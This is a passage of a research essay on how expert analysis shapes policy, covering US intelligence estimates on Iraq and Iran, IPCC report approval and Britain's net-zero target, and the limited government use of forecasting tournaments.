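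These figures are probably too favourable. The group invited only people its staff already knew, most of those invited didn't reply, and an official who felt reassured by an assessment might well call it influential. About 73% of respondents also said they had wished for better intelligence for policy decisions frequently or every time. They saw room for improvement in predictions and in analysis tied directly to policy options, and the producer-consumer model discourages analysts from supplying the latter.

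Barry and colleagues got a different impression in the early 1990s from about 20 interviews and three seminars with more than 60 intelligence officers and officials. They reported that policymakers wanted facts and were often uninterested in the agencies' predictions, or hostile to them. Attitudes may have changed in the 30 years between the two studies. Officials may also like the idea of predictions more than the predictions they receive.

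Scholars are further outside government than intelligence analysts, and officials seem to use scholars' work mainly as background. For *2011 Policymaker Survey*, Avey and Desch (2013) tried to contact 915 people who had held senior national security jobs under George H. W. Bush, Bill Clinton or George W. Bush, and got 234 usable replies. Asked how they related the arguments in social science to their work, 13% said the arguments applied directly, 69% said they provided intellectual background and 19% said they provided a common language. Using research as background is close to what Weiss meant by conceptual use.

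Far more of the same officials wanted scholars as informal advisers (87%) than as formal participants in making policy (36%), and 72% wanted them to create new knowledge. Almost all (97%) called case studies of current events very or somewhat useful, while 59% thought formal mathematical models were of little or no use. When Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues asked again about scholars' roles for the *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report* (2023), 76% wanted informal advisers. But only 291 of the 3,579 people they contacted replied, and the sample now included trade and development officials, so the lower figure may not reflect a change of opinion.

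One of Avey and Desch's results does not fit the cultural explanation well. A blog post from LSE (2014) quotes their finding that the gap between what scholars do and what officials need was widest among the most senior officials, and tended to be wider among the more educated ones. If language were the main problem, the more educated officials should have found the research more useful. Avey and Desch suggest that people who are familiar with advanced techniques also learn the limits of those techniques. This resembles the laboratory finding that people who know more about a subject give less weight to advice, although a survey about academic research is only indirect evidence about intelligence.

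Marrin's argument also depends on officials being able to make their own assessments, and many may not be able to do so for AI. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports on a 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, respondents complain that senior officials lack technical expertise and that government has "no independent capacity for evaluation". Such officials should have more use for outside analysis, because it would not duplicate their own. But the respondents feared that the officials were relying on AI companies instead. Officials without an independent view may adopt the view of the people they meet most often.

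### Three estimates

Two sets of assessments about Iraq and one about Iran allow a closer comparison. The Iran set and one of the Iraq sets were National Intelligence Estimates, which are formal judgements that the US intelligence agencies agree on. The other Iraq set, about the country after the war, went through a similar process.

| | Iraqi weapons, October 2002 | Post-war Iraq, January 2003 | Iran's nuclear programme, 2007 |
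|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Congress | Accounts differ | Congress |
| Choice still open | Whether Congress would authorise war | How to prepare for an occupation | Whether to attack Iran or rely on diplomacy and sanctions |
| Main judgement | Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme | Building a democracy would be long and difficult, with a risk of violence | Iran had stopped work on nuclear weapons in 2003 |
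| Readers at the time | Officials and Congress | Officials across the national security agencies | Officials and Congress, and the public in summary |
| What happened | Congress authorised the war | The invasion went ahead in March 2003 | The United States did not attack |

U.S. intelligence agencies' estimate of Iraq's weapons was wrong. After a year-long investigation, the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that the agencies had overstated their evidence or made claims it didn't support (Northern Nevada Business Weekly, *Senate report condemns Iraq prewar intelligence*). Lawmakers received the estimate while they were debating the war, so it may have changed some votes, but it's less likely to have changed the administration's mind. Paul Pillar, who coordinated the agencies' assessments of Iraq from 2000 to 2005, said that no policymaker in the administration asked him for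 one until a year into the war (Carnegie Endowment, 2006). FPRI (2006), a foreign policy think tank, points out in reply that he could have ordered assessments himself, and that raising problems officials had overlooked was part of his job.

Pillar wrote the two assessments of post-war Iraq. They warned that people who had suffered under Saddam Hussein would take revenge unless the occupying forces prevented it, that Iran would try to shape the new Iraq, and that al-Qaeda would probably take advantage of the war. It's unclear who asked for them. A press report quoted in NDN's *Intelligence reports predicted Iraq chaos* names Richard Haass, then head of policy planning at the State Department, as the person who requested them. This seems to contradict Pillar's statement that nobody asked, but both could be true if the idea was Pillar's and Haass agreed to make the formal request.

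The warnings reached the right offices. The list of recipients ran to 81 pages and included the deputy national security adviser, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush was told twice of Iraq challenges*. Around the same time, Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld publicly suggested that Iraqis would welcome American troops as liberators. Jay Rockefeller, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in the committee's 2007 press release on the assessments that the agencies had given the administration "plenty of warning". He told reporters that the administration had planned for none of the difficulties.

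Rockefeller's account benefits from hindsight. The committee's senior Republican, Christopher Bond, objected that its report picked out the warnings that later seemed important. President Bush said that he had heard many warnings before the war, that only some had come true, and that he had weighed the risks against the rewards. The analysts had also made at least one bad forecast, that a rise in terrorism caused by the war would fade within three to five years. But the assessments were broadly right about Iraq, and they arrived while there was still time to decide how to prepare for an occupation, the choice they were most relevant to.

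The Iran estimate embarrassed the Bush administration, which had been warning about Iran's nuclear ambitions for years. Its main conclusions became public in December 2007, and H-Diplo's *RJISSF Policy Roundtable III-1* (2023) still calls it controversial. Bush wrote in his memoir that it had tied his hands, because he could hardly explain attacking the nuclear facilities of a country whose weapons programme his own agencies said had stopped. This is unusually direct testimony that an estimate influenced a decision, but it comes from the person who made the decision. He might not have attacked Iran anyway, since the United States was already fighting two wars.

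### How well the explanations fit

Accuracy doesn't explain which of these assessments mattered, because the mistaken one about weapons got far more attention than the two better ones about post-war Iraq. *Sometimes the CIA is Right*, in The National Interest, tells readers not to feel bad if they missed those two.

The cultural explanation also fits poorly, because a politician could understand, as written, the warning that democracy in Iraq would be "a long, difficult and probably turbulent process".

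Marrin's argument that duplication leads to neglect does better. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, Pillar said that the assessments of post-war Iraq had used almost no secret information. They relied on history, culture and geography, subjects on which any senior official could claim to have a view. Some officials also did intelligence work themselves. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on Intelligence Activities Relating to Iraq* (2008) examined such work by two groups inside the Pentagon's policy office. If officials do their own analysis when they dislike the agencies' version, duplication can result from disagreement as well as cause neglect.

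But duplication doesn't explain Iran, where the agencies contradicted the administration's own view of the country's programme and, on Bush's account, still limited what he could do. Davis's argument about blame fits better. An official who quietly overrules a secret assessment takes little extra risk, because few people will ever know. Once the conclusions are public, the official has to defend overruling them at the time, and will look much worse if the policy fails. One senior official evidently didn't think the assessments were being ignored, since he complained to Davis's colleagues that every assessment finding fault with a policy amounted to making policy, because it gave Congress ammunition to refuse the money.

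Publicity also gives officials a reason to influence the analysis before it comes out. Rovner blames the weapons estimate on a complete collapse in relations between the agencies and policymakers, whose pressure affected how analysts treated worst-case scenarios. Two official inquiries asked analysts whether anybody had twisted their arms, and the analysts said no. Pillar thought this was the wrong question. He described managers approving drafts more easily when they suited the administration, because the managers wanted to avoid giving policymakers unwelcome conclusions. In a passage quoted by the Sun Journal, he wrote that analysts "felt a strong wind consistently blowing in one direction".

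Pillar thought that without the pressure, the agencies would still have believed that Iraq had the weapons, though with more caveats and different emphasis. He saw a clearer case of politicisation in the claim that Iraq was allied with al-Qaeda. The agencies had never judged that there was anything close to an alliance, so supporters of the war quoted scraps of raw intelligence instead. This let them set aside the analysis while using the agencies' own reports to make their case look credible.

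None of the explanations covers everything, and three cases are too few to rank them with much confidence. Duplication and blame together explain a good deal. Officials overrule a judgement when they feel able to make it themselves, but they find it harder to do so when others are watching. Politicisation also becomes more tempting when Congress or the public will see an estimate, because the estimate is then more useful as support. Cultural differences probably matter more for routine work than for decisions about war.

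### Briefers, tailored memos and analysts in policy offices

Intelligence officers have tried many ways to make their work more useful. The president and a few senior officials get the President's Daily Brief, and have briefers who can answer questions. A guide in War on the Rocks, an online national security magazine, says that these people are well served, and is written for the "intelligence-deprived" officials below them. This neglect matters because lower-level officials usually draw up the options their superiors choose from. One deputy secretary of state or defence (Barry and colleagues don't say which) noticed a row of silent people at the back of his weekly briefings. When he learned that they were the experts, he cancelled the briefings and had informal chats with them instead.

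Tailored memos serve a similar purpose. One senior intelligence officer wrote short private papers on current policy debates without getting other agencies to agree on the text. A CIA officer gave an assistant secretary the ten best reports from his region each week. Officials also liked "opportunity analysis", the agencies' term for analysis of ways to advance an existing policy. One such memo explained why a foreign leader kept making anti-American statements and what might soften his hostility.

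Some of this work clearly changed what officials did. The head of a negotiating team asked how the other country was likely to behave, and learned that it planned to exploit divisions among the Americans. He rearranged his team's responsibilities to limit the damage. In the early 1980s, American officials opposed a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Europe. They criticised the analysis they were getting, and the analysts improved it. Barry and colleagues say the improved version helped change the policy from opposing the pipeline to limiting Europe's dependence on Soviet gas.

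The negotiating advice, like the outside reviewers' change to OpenAI's retraining procedure, helped people do better at something they had already decided to do. The pipeline case is more impressive because the policy itself changed. But Barry and colleagues collected these success stories from people with good relations, and they have no count of the memos and briefings that achieved nothing.

Gomez would go further and place analysts permanently in policy offices at every level. They would join discussions as officials developed their ideas, while colleagues at the agencies kept writing and sending conventional assessments. This is a sensible response to the duplication problem, because an analyst who is present while officials form their own assessment can contribute to it instead of sending a competing one afterward.

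Closer contact between analysts and policymakers can help a policy run more smoothly without making anyone reconsider it, as American policy on Lebanon in the early 1980s shows. State Department analysts saw the reports of the president's special envoy and could give him timely help. CIA analysts didn't know what he was doing, so their expertise went unused. Yet Barry and colleagues also report that outside observers thought policymakers had failed to heed intelligence warnings about Lebanon.

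The main objection to closer ties is still Kent's, that analysts who share an office with officials may come to share their hopes. AI evaluators who work inside companies face a similar problem. Carmen Medina, a career CIA officer who favoured closer ties, admitted that serving officials' needs and staying neutral were not fully compatible, but she thought analysts should choose influence anyway. Gomez replies that outright attempts to distort analysis are rare and that reviews of some prominent accusations found none. This is only partly reassuring, because such reviews would miss the subtle pressure Pillar described. Gomez's argument that separation offers little protection is stronger, because the agencies were already separate from the policy departments when they produced the estimate of Iraq's weapons.

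### Why reform commissions keep finding the same problem

Official inquiries have recommended closer ties between analysts and policymakers for more than 70 years. Gomez lists reviews from 1949, 1971, 1975, 1996, 2001 and 2005 that raised the issue in some form. Kerbel and Olcott compare several of them in more detail. In 1966, a CIA inspector general's study found that nobody had defined what the government needed, so the agencies collected everything just in case. In 1971, a White House budget review blamed consumers of intelligence, who often failed to specify what they wanted. In 1976, a Senate committee complained that senior officials rarely, if ever, took the time to tell analysts how to make their work more useful. In 1996, a commission called for better direction from policymakers and for intelligence to be "closer to those it serves".

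The repetition may be partly because governments never seriously tried the remedy, since the basic separation between analysts and policymakers has survived since 1947. But relations did become closer. By the early 1990s, participants in Barry and colleagues' seminars were describing closeness as the new orthodoxy, yet the 1996 commission still found much the same fault.

A more likely reason is that reorganisation mostly changes the agencies, while much of the problem lies with the officials. A government can create a new centre, merge two offices or relocate analysts more easily than it can make a busy cabinet secretary read a paper or explain what was wrong with it. CIA's *Intelligence Community and Policymaker Integration* (2014) notes that many officials serve limited terms and arrive knowing little or nothing about intelligence, so analysts have to rebuild the relationship after every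 change of staff. Reorganisation also doesn't change who will take the blame for a bad decision, which on Davis's account is why officials want to make the final judgement themselves.

Officials also have little reason to say what they need, because they don't pay for intelligence. The Senate committee observed in 1976 that officials treated it as a free good and asked for information about everything. Lowenthal later compared the agencies' reports to newspaper subscriptions that nobody had ordered or had to pay for. If officials had to give something up for each report, they would at least have to decide which ones they wanted.

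The agencies know little about what happens to their work. Kerbel and Olcott wrote in 2010 that almost none of the systems for delivering it had an easy way to check who used it or for what. Most analytic offices either kept such figures secret or didn't collect them. The agencies could count the reports they had produced, but a commission checking whether the last round of reforms had worked would mostly have had to ask people for their impressions.

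## What have IPCC reports changed in climate policy?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews published research on climate change for the world's governments but does no research of its own. Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set it up in 1988. Since then, volunteer scientists have written six full assessments for it, covering the physical climate, the effects of warming and ways to limit warming. They have also written shorter special reports on particular topics.

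The IPCC's 195 member governments are much more involved in its work than American officials are in intelligence estimates. They commission the reports, comment on drafts and negotiate the wording of the summaries. If helping to produce an assessment makes people act on it, IPCC reports should be very influential. The reports have clearly affected what governments say jointly about climate change, but it is harder to find national decisions they changed.

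### How a report is made

Governments first agree to produce a report and decide when they want it. Officials and experts then draft an outline, which governments approve. *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck, 2022) describes disputes over single terms even at this stage. For example, some governments have opposed mentioning "fossil fuel" because oil producers wanted to direct attention elsewhere.

Governments and observer organisations then nominate scientists, and those selected write the chapters without officials present. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. The authors have to answer every comment. *Science for transformative change* (2024) reports that for the most recent assessment, nearly 800 experts reviewed more than 66,000 articles, received 200,000 comments and produced over 8,000 pages.

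Few ministers will read 8,000 pages, so each report includes a Summary for Policymakers of about 30 pages. Governments send written comments on the draft summary, and the authors revise it. Government delegates then meet with the authors, usually for a week, and go through it line by line, approving each sentence once nobody objects. If delegates can't agree on a sentence, they discuss it with the authors in a side room. If they still can't agree, they can record the disagreement in a footnote or drop the passage.

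The IPCC (2024) calls this procedure "approval". Governments "accept" the full report behind the summary, which means they recognise it as comprehensive, objective and balanced without negotiating its sentences. The synthesis report combines the findings of the main reports, and governments "adopt" it section by section.

The authors have some power in these meetings, because every change has to be consistent with the full report and the IPCC would face severe criticism if governments overruled the authors. The philosopher John Broome, an author in 2014, recalled that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, the delegates suddenly became more cooperative, and the two sides agreed the next day.

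Most changes to IPCC policymaker summaries come before the meeting where government delegates approve them. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared drafts of eight summaries with the final versions. All eight grew, by 17 to 53%. In the summary they examined most closely, on the effects of climate change, 598 of the 886 changes were made before the meeting began. Those earlier changes mostly made the text clearer, more rigorous or better explained, while changes at the meeting focused more on policy relevance. The research team, which included Christopher Field, who had been one of the IPCC's leaders, judged the purpose of each change itself, but the word counts don't depend on that judgement.

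### What approval buys and what it costs

Governments can't easily disown a text they have approved. In 2009 the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, reminded a UN summit that "your own governments" had approved its latest assessment. Delegates generally expect nobody to dispute an approved statement in other negotiations. One author interviewed for *Science for transformative change* thought this took arguments about science "off the table" and saved everybody a lot of time. Another said that six well-chosen white European men could write a very good report, but that it would have a fraction of the impact because the rest of the world wouldn't see it as representative. Cash and colleagues would say such a report lacked legitimacy.

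Governments can still back away from an IPCC report if they are willing to do it openly, whereas an official can ignore a secret intelligence estimate without objecting publicly. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a report on limiting warming to 1.5 °C, then had the record of the meeting state that it did not endorse all the findings. At that year's UN climate conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed "welcoming" the report.

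Approval also takes time, and sometimes content is lost. The best-known example is the 2014 report on mitigation, which means limiting climate change by cutting emissions or removing greenhouse gases from the air. According to IISD's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), the draft had attracted more than 38,000 comments before representatives of 107 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary.

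The Harvard economist Robert Stavins shared responsibility for the section on international cooperation. In *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014), he writes that delegates reached it at about 10 p.m. on the Friday and were unwilling to discuss it in the full meeting. A smaller group got two hours to find acceptable wording. When the full meeting approved the result at about 3 a.m., almost 75% of the text had been removed, including nearly all the explanations and examples. Mach and colleagues, who started from an earlier draft, measured a cut of 66%, from 677 words to 233.

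Many members of the smaller group were also negotiating for their countries in the UN climate talks that led to the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty under which countries set their own emissions targets. They rejected anything that might weaken their bargaining positions, and one country's objection could be enough to remove a sentence. Stavins blamed the procedure rather than the delegates. He thought that having negotiators approve a critical assessment of research on their own negotiations gave them an impossible conflict of interest.

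The same summary lost three figures, and ten panels within other figures, that showed emissions by region or income group. The political scientist David Victor, who helped write the report, told National Geographic (2014) that the countries objecting to them included Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia. The UN talks divided countries into only two groups, developed and developing. A chart that separated middle-income countries from poor ones could have supported demands that middle-income countries do more.

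The three scientists leading the mitigation work replied to Stavins in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014). They pointed out that the authors had agreed to the final wording and that the full report still contained everything cut from the summary. They also saw the intense discussions as a sign that governments took scientific views very seriously. Delegates surely wouldn't have argued past midnight over a text they expected nobody to use, but Stavins's account suggests they were thinking about how other countries might use it against them.

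Some findings survive government opposition. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed a finding about the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted over time. This finding is the basis of the carbon budget, the amount the world can still emit before warming passes a given level. *Changing climate change* reports that it was apparently the last part of that summary to win approval, and that the summary's authors had heard rumours of resistance and prepared for it. The passage on cumulative emissions ended up 90% longer than in the draft. Delegates probably find it harder to argue with a physical relationship than with a verdict on whether a treaty worked. If so, approval gives governments an agreed account of the climate but removes some of the evidence about their own policies that they need to choose better ones.

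Stavins didn't want to abolish government approval. In Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, he credited it with giving the IPCC political credibility and forcing governments to pay attention to the reports. It also got them to agree unanimously that people are causing dangerous climate change. But he wanted the public to pay more attention to the technical summary and the chapters, which governments don't edit.

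### Who uses the reports

*Introducing the Topical Collection* repeats a question that Hoesung Lee, then the IPCC's chair, asked in 2015: what use are the reports if many of the intended users can't find them, understand them or apply them to their work? Researchers have tried to answer this by tracing citations, testing politicians and interviewing authors.

*How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues, 2022) found 10,846 documents on climate change in a database of about 800,000 policy documents. Earlier work by members of the same team had found that policy documents cited only 1.2% of 191,276 climate papers, which was still more than twice the rate for research in general (below 0.5%). Policy documents cited review papers more often than ordinary articles, which is mildly encouraging for organisations that write reviews.

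These counts are weak evidence of influence on decisions. The database treats the IPCC itself as a policy source, and the IPCC cites more climate papers than any other organisation in it. Some of the papers counted as reaching policy have therefore been cited only by other scientists. Organisations can also cite research in order to argue against it. The Heartland Institute, an American think tank that critics accuse of spreading climate misinformation, cited 12,914 climate papers, while documents from the British government's website cited 4,725.

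Bornmann and colleagues also point out that documents cite fewer sources the closer they are to a decision. An IPCC report has thousands of references, a briefing for a minister has few, and a law usually has none. Citation counts are therefore least reliable for measuring influence on the decisions themselves.

*Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* (Kenny and Geese, 2025) tested whether politicians knew one of the IPCC's most widely reported findings, its 2022 conclusion that global emissions must peak by 2025 to keep warming to 1.5 °C. In autumn 2023, Kenny and Geese asked 100 British members of Parliament to pick the date from six options between 2025 and 2050. Just under 15% chose correctly, slightly fewer than the 17% expected from random guessing. The British public did about as well. Labour members did better than Conservatives (27% against 8.5%). The survey excluded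 ministers, who may have known more.

An MP can support a sensible climate policy without knowing that date, and ministers have officials to read reports for them. But British politicians could easily have heard about this finding, which newspapers from the *Guardian* to the *Daily Mail* reported. It seems unlikely that many of them used the report's details to choose between policies.

Pollitt and colleagues argued in 2024 that policymakers typically use IPCC reports to justify climate action, not to design policies. A co-author's institute summarises their case in New Economic Thinking's *The Role of the IPCC in Assessing Actionable Evidence for Climate Policymaking*. They think officials treat the IPCC as a general source of information and rarely cite its mitigation reports in policy documents, though these should be the most useful for policy. They have an interest in this argument,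 since they offer their own economic model as a better source of advice, but their explanation is plausible. A minister deciding whether to subsidise heat pumps or ban gas boilers needs an answer this year, about one country, while the IPCC publishes global scenarios about twice a decade.

Governments also use the reports symbolically in diplomacy. *The Politics of Approval* (2024) describes how countries that have argued over a summary keep arguing after its approval, now citing the new text to support their national positions.

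The authors themselves are more positive. The 18 interviewed in 2020 for *Science for transformative change* thought the IPCC had largely succeeded in influencing policy, though one called its reports "almost incidental" to the building of a global consensus. About 60 were invited, so those who agreed may have been unusually committed, and only three of the 18 came from the global South. The study finds that the IPCC has influenced international negotiations but has had limited success with national policies.

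The timing of IPCC reports is weak evidence of the IPCC's international influence, though the case for that influence often rests on it. The first assessment came out in 1990, and countries agreed a climate convention in 1992. The second preceded the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding limits on emissions, and the fifth preceded the Paris Agreement. But IPCC reports usually come out two or three years before major negotiations, so a treaty would often follow a report even if the report had no effect on it. In a chapter of De Pryck and Hulme's *Influence* (2022), Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist call the account of reports leading to treaties far too simple, because many things besides knowledge affect climate policy. Some scholars, however, argue that neither the convention nor the Kyoto Protocol would have been possible without the IPCC.

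### Relevant but not prescriptive

The IPCC's reports are supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. They can describe the probable effects of a carbon tax, but they can't tell a country to introduce one. Ottmar Edenhofer, who helped lead the 2014 mitigation report, compared scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators who choose the route.

The IPCC used to have an explicit role in advising governments. For its first assessment, one of its three working groups considered how governments should respond to climate change. Governments then set up a separate committee to negotiate a treaty, and the IPCC gave up its advisory role, as *Reports* (2022) recounts. Some governments still watch closely whether its reports make recommendations. At a meeting in Berlin, Saudi Arabia and China wanted the summary to say that the report did not recommend particular goals. Switzerland,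 Norway and Tanzania thought this was unnecessary, since IPCC reports never do. The delegates agreed on a sentence saying that the report assessed options without recommending any.

Critics think the rule makes the reports less useful. Lidskog and Sundqvist argue that because the Paris Agreement left countries to set their own targets, governments now need advice on how to meet them, and the IPCC must provide it to stay relevant. Pollitt and colleagues think the reports prescribe policy despite the rule. Most of the models behind the IPCC's scenarios assume that a single global carbon price is the efficient policy, so they make every other policy look more expensive. On this view, the IPCC favors a policy without acknowledging or defending it.

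The complaint about hidden assumptions is strong, but the IPCC could meet it by using more varied models, without giving explicit advice. Governments in Berlin deleted paragraphs that only assessed research on cooperation, so they would hardly have approved recommendations. PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* quotes Edenhofer as saying that the IPCC must find a way to include policy assessments in its approved summaries or risk becoming less relevant. Stavins doubted that this was possible for international cooperation under the existing rules.

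Global advice might not help much. One social scientist who worked on the IPCC reports said that a carbon tax could be very effective in one place and fail in another, so it was hard to call it a good tool in general. A national advisory body has only one country to consider and doesn't need 195 governments to agree to its conclusions.

### From the 1.5 °C report to Britain's net-zero law

Britain has had such an adviser since 2008, when Parliament passed the Climate Change Act. The act committed the country to cutting greenhouse gas emissions 80% below their 1990 level by 2050. It also created the Climate Change Committee, an independent body that advises on targets and reports to Parliament every year on progress. The government must respond to each report.

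When countries adopted the Paris Agreement, they promised to try to limit warming to 1.5 °C and asked the IPCC to report on what this would involve. That report led to Britain's net-zero target. *Reports* describes how the request took scientists by surprise. They had little research comparing 1.5 °C with 2 °C, so the IPCC called for new studies and set a deadline for them. The report concluded that to hold warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot, the world would have to bring its net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by around 2050.

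| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2016 | The Climate Change Committee advises that it is too early to set a net-zero target |
| April 2018 | Claire Perry, the minister responsible, says the government will ask the committee about its long-term target once the IPCC has reported |
| 8 October 2018 | The IPCC publishes its report on 1.5 °C |
| 15 October 2018 | The UK, Scottish and Welsh governments ask the committee for advice |
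| 2 May 2019 | The committee recommends that the UK reach net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050 |
| 12 June 2019 | The government puts the new target before Parliament |
| 27 June 2019 | The target becomes law |

The report had less influence on the law than the timing suggests. The law followed in less than nine months, but the government had promised to ask for advice six months before the report came out, so the findings can't have caused that promise. Every other government received the same report, and the United States responded by distancing itself from it. The report mattered more as an occasion to reopen the question and as evidence for the committee. It also helped legally, because the act allows ministers to change the 2050 target only after significant developments in climate science or in international law or policy, though the Paris Agreement might have met that condition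 by itself.

The committee worked out how Britain could reach net zero, sector by sector, and recommended a date, which the IPCC is not allowed to do. It estimated that the annual cost in 2050 would be 1–2% of national income, the same range that Parliament had accepted in 2008 for the weaker target. When the finance minister, Philip Hammond, warned that net zero would cost more than £1 trillion, the prime minister, Theresa May, could answer him with an estimate from the government's own official adviser.

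The act made the change easy. Ministers had to get the committee's advice before altering the target, and had to publish their reasons if they proposed something different from what it recommended. This duty was limited, because it would not have made them explain a decision to leave the target at 80%, although the committee could have raised the matter in its next progress report. The act probably helped more by giving ministers a target they could change with a short order. The order replaced 80% with 100%, and the House of Commons approved it without a vote. Similarly, the American cities that ran trials with the Behavioural Insights Team were much better at changing letters they already sent than at introducing new ones.

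Politics could also explain some of this. Climate protesters blocked roads in London in April 2019, and the House of Commons declared a climate emergency the day before the committee published its advice. May had already announced her resignation when she proposed the target, and she may have wanted it as a legacy. The committee and the act both existed in 2016, when the target stayed the same.

The committee probably did the most to turn the IPCC's finding into a British decision. Without it, ministers would have had a global date but no official view of what that date meant for Britain. The act made the committee's advice easy to put into law. The IPCC report added to the committee's evidence and gave the government an occasion to ask for advice, so the change might well have come later without the report. The 2023 survey fits this account, because if most MPs couldn't identify the IPCC's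 best-known recent finding, Parliament was probably relying on somebody else to read the reports.

The government didn't take all of the committee's advice. The committee wanted Britain to meet the target without paying for emission cuts abroad, but ministers kept the option of paying for them. A target is also easier to pass than the measures needed to meet it. Kenny and Geese cite the committee's 2024 report as showing that Britain was off track for its 2030 goal.

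### The seventh assessment

Some of the IPCC's plans for its seventh assessment, now under way, respond to complaints about usefulness. In *Science for climate action*, Jim Skea, its current chair, promises more attention to adaptation, or adjusting to the effects of climate change. The IPCC will revise its technical guidelines on adaptation to cover setting goals, assessing risks, and planning and monitoring the work. The report on the effects of climate change will have a chapter on finance for the first time. A finance ministry or a city planning flood defences could use this material more directly than a global scenario.

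Countries review their collective progress under the Paris Agreement every five years, and the next review is due in 2028. At meetings in early 2025 and that October, governments could not agree on a schedule for the IPCC's next main reports, partly because they disagreed about whether the reports had to be ready for that review. If the reports come out after the review, negotiators will have to rely largely on the sixth assessment, whose main volumes date from 2021 and 2022.

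## Why have governments made little use of forecasting tournaments?

An IPCC report takes years to write and rarely answers the specific question a minister has to decide. Forecasting platforms can give a numerical answer to a narrow question within days, and anyone can later check how accurate it was. In the 2010s, American intelligence agencies funded two large forecasting projects but made almost no use of either, even though both did well in tests of accuracy.

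In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, for example $1, if an event happens. If a contract on a North Korean nuclear test sells for $0.60, the traders collectively think a test is about 60% likely. In a prediction poll, people state their probabilities directly and an algorithm combines them. In a forecasting tournament, people compete and the organisers score everyone's forecasts once the outcomes are known. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

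### The American market and the Good Judgment Project

In 2010, the intelligence agencies' research funder, IARPA, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence launched the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on the agencies' classified network. Participants traded points instead of money, to avoid conflicts of interest. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts. A later comparison found those forecasts more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports.

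Yet one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports had ever cited the market, or one for every 9,500 to 19,000 forecasts. Citations may understate its use, since the same official said that the agencies' rules for documenting conclusions made the market's output hard to cite. Some analysts may have looked at a price without citing it. But even if they did so ten times as often as they cited the market, they would still have consulted it for very few reports.

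From 2010 to 2015, IARPA also paid for a tournament in which teams of researchers competed to get the best forecasts out of prediction polls. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. It put its volunteers into teams and trained them to start from how often similar events had happened before. It also identified the most consistently accurate volunteers, whom it called superforecasters, and gave their forecasts more weight.

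Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* reports that the project's algorithm also pushed the group's average away from 50%, so that 80% might become 95% and 30% might become 15%. The reasoning is that each forecaster has seen only part of the evidence and is therefore less confident than someone who had seen all of it. The agencies circulated the project's training course among analysts, but none of the officials whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to put the results of a prediction poll into a finished report.

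The market's immediate problem was that nobody wanted to run it. IARPA develops new methods, then looks for a "transition partner", another agency that will run them routinely. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates, took over the market but later handed it back. IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system wasn't their job, and the money ran out in 2020. For a similar reason, American cities dropped most of the new letters they had tested.

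### What officials blamed

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals between June 2021 and May 2022. The interviewees ranged from regional analysts to a national security adviser, and all knew about the market or the tournament. The researchers checked each person's answers against five possible explanations, and an answer could count towards more than one.

Fifteen people (60%) pointed to bureaucratic politics. Analysts had no professional reason to use the forecasts, and no office had the job of promoting them. "When everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible," one said. Some thought the market also threatened people, because it gave a junior analyst's view the same weight as a senior one's and recorded who had been wrong. Arc Digital reports that Tetlock similarly suspects the agencies dropped their tournaments because the results had shown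 how inaccurate seasoned professionals could be.

Fourteen of the 25 respondents (56%) described a lack of interest in probabilities, mostly among policymakers, and 12 (48%) said people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. One former analyst had assumed that the market was for bored colleagues without "an actual job". Only two respondents (8%) said the platforms were hard to use, and only two said the platforms' methods were hard to trust.

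Samotin and colleagues think the lack of interest matters most, because it could explain much of the rest. If a senior official had asked to see the crowd's forecast in every briefing, analysts would have had a reason to supply it. Most of the interviewees who complained about lack of interest wanted such a champion, ideally one who controlled a budget. City employees likewise thought leaders' priorities mattered more than stronger evidence. But senior officials change jobs often, so a system that depends on one of them may end when that person leaves.

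The percentages are less reliable than they look. The gap between 60% and 48% is three people and could easily be chance. The researchers mostly approached people already connected with forecasting projects, who may be more willing to blame the bureaucracy than the forecasts. Their main question was how to get new forecasting initiatives "past the R&D stage" and make them permanent, which naturally leads people to talk about budgets, mandates and sponsors, and they didn't ask directly why the market had failed.

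The 8% for lack of transparency is probably too low for the same reason. When the researchers asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in an intelligence report, most interviewees wanted an explanation of the method, and several wanted to know who was in the crowd. One said that readers struggled to interpret a probability without the logic behind it, which neither project had collected systematically. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* claims that missing reasons can put off academics, journalists and executives altogether. Yaniv's account of why people discount advice would predict this, since a market price is an opinion without visible reasons.

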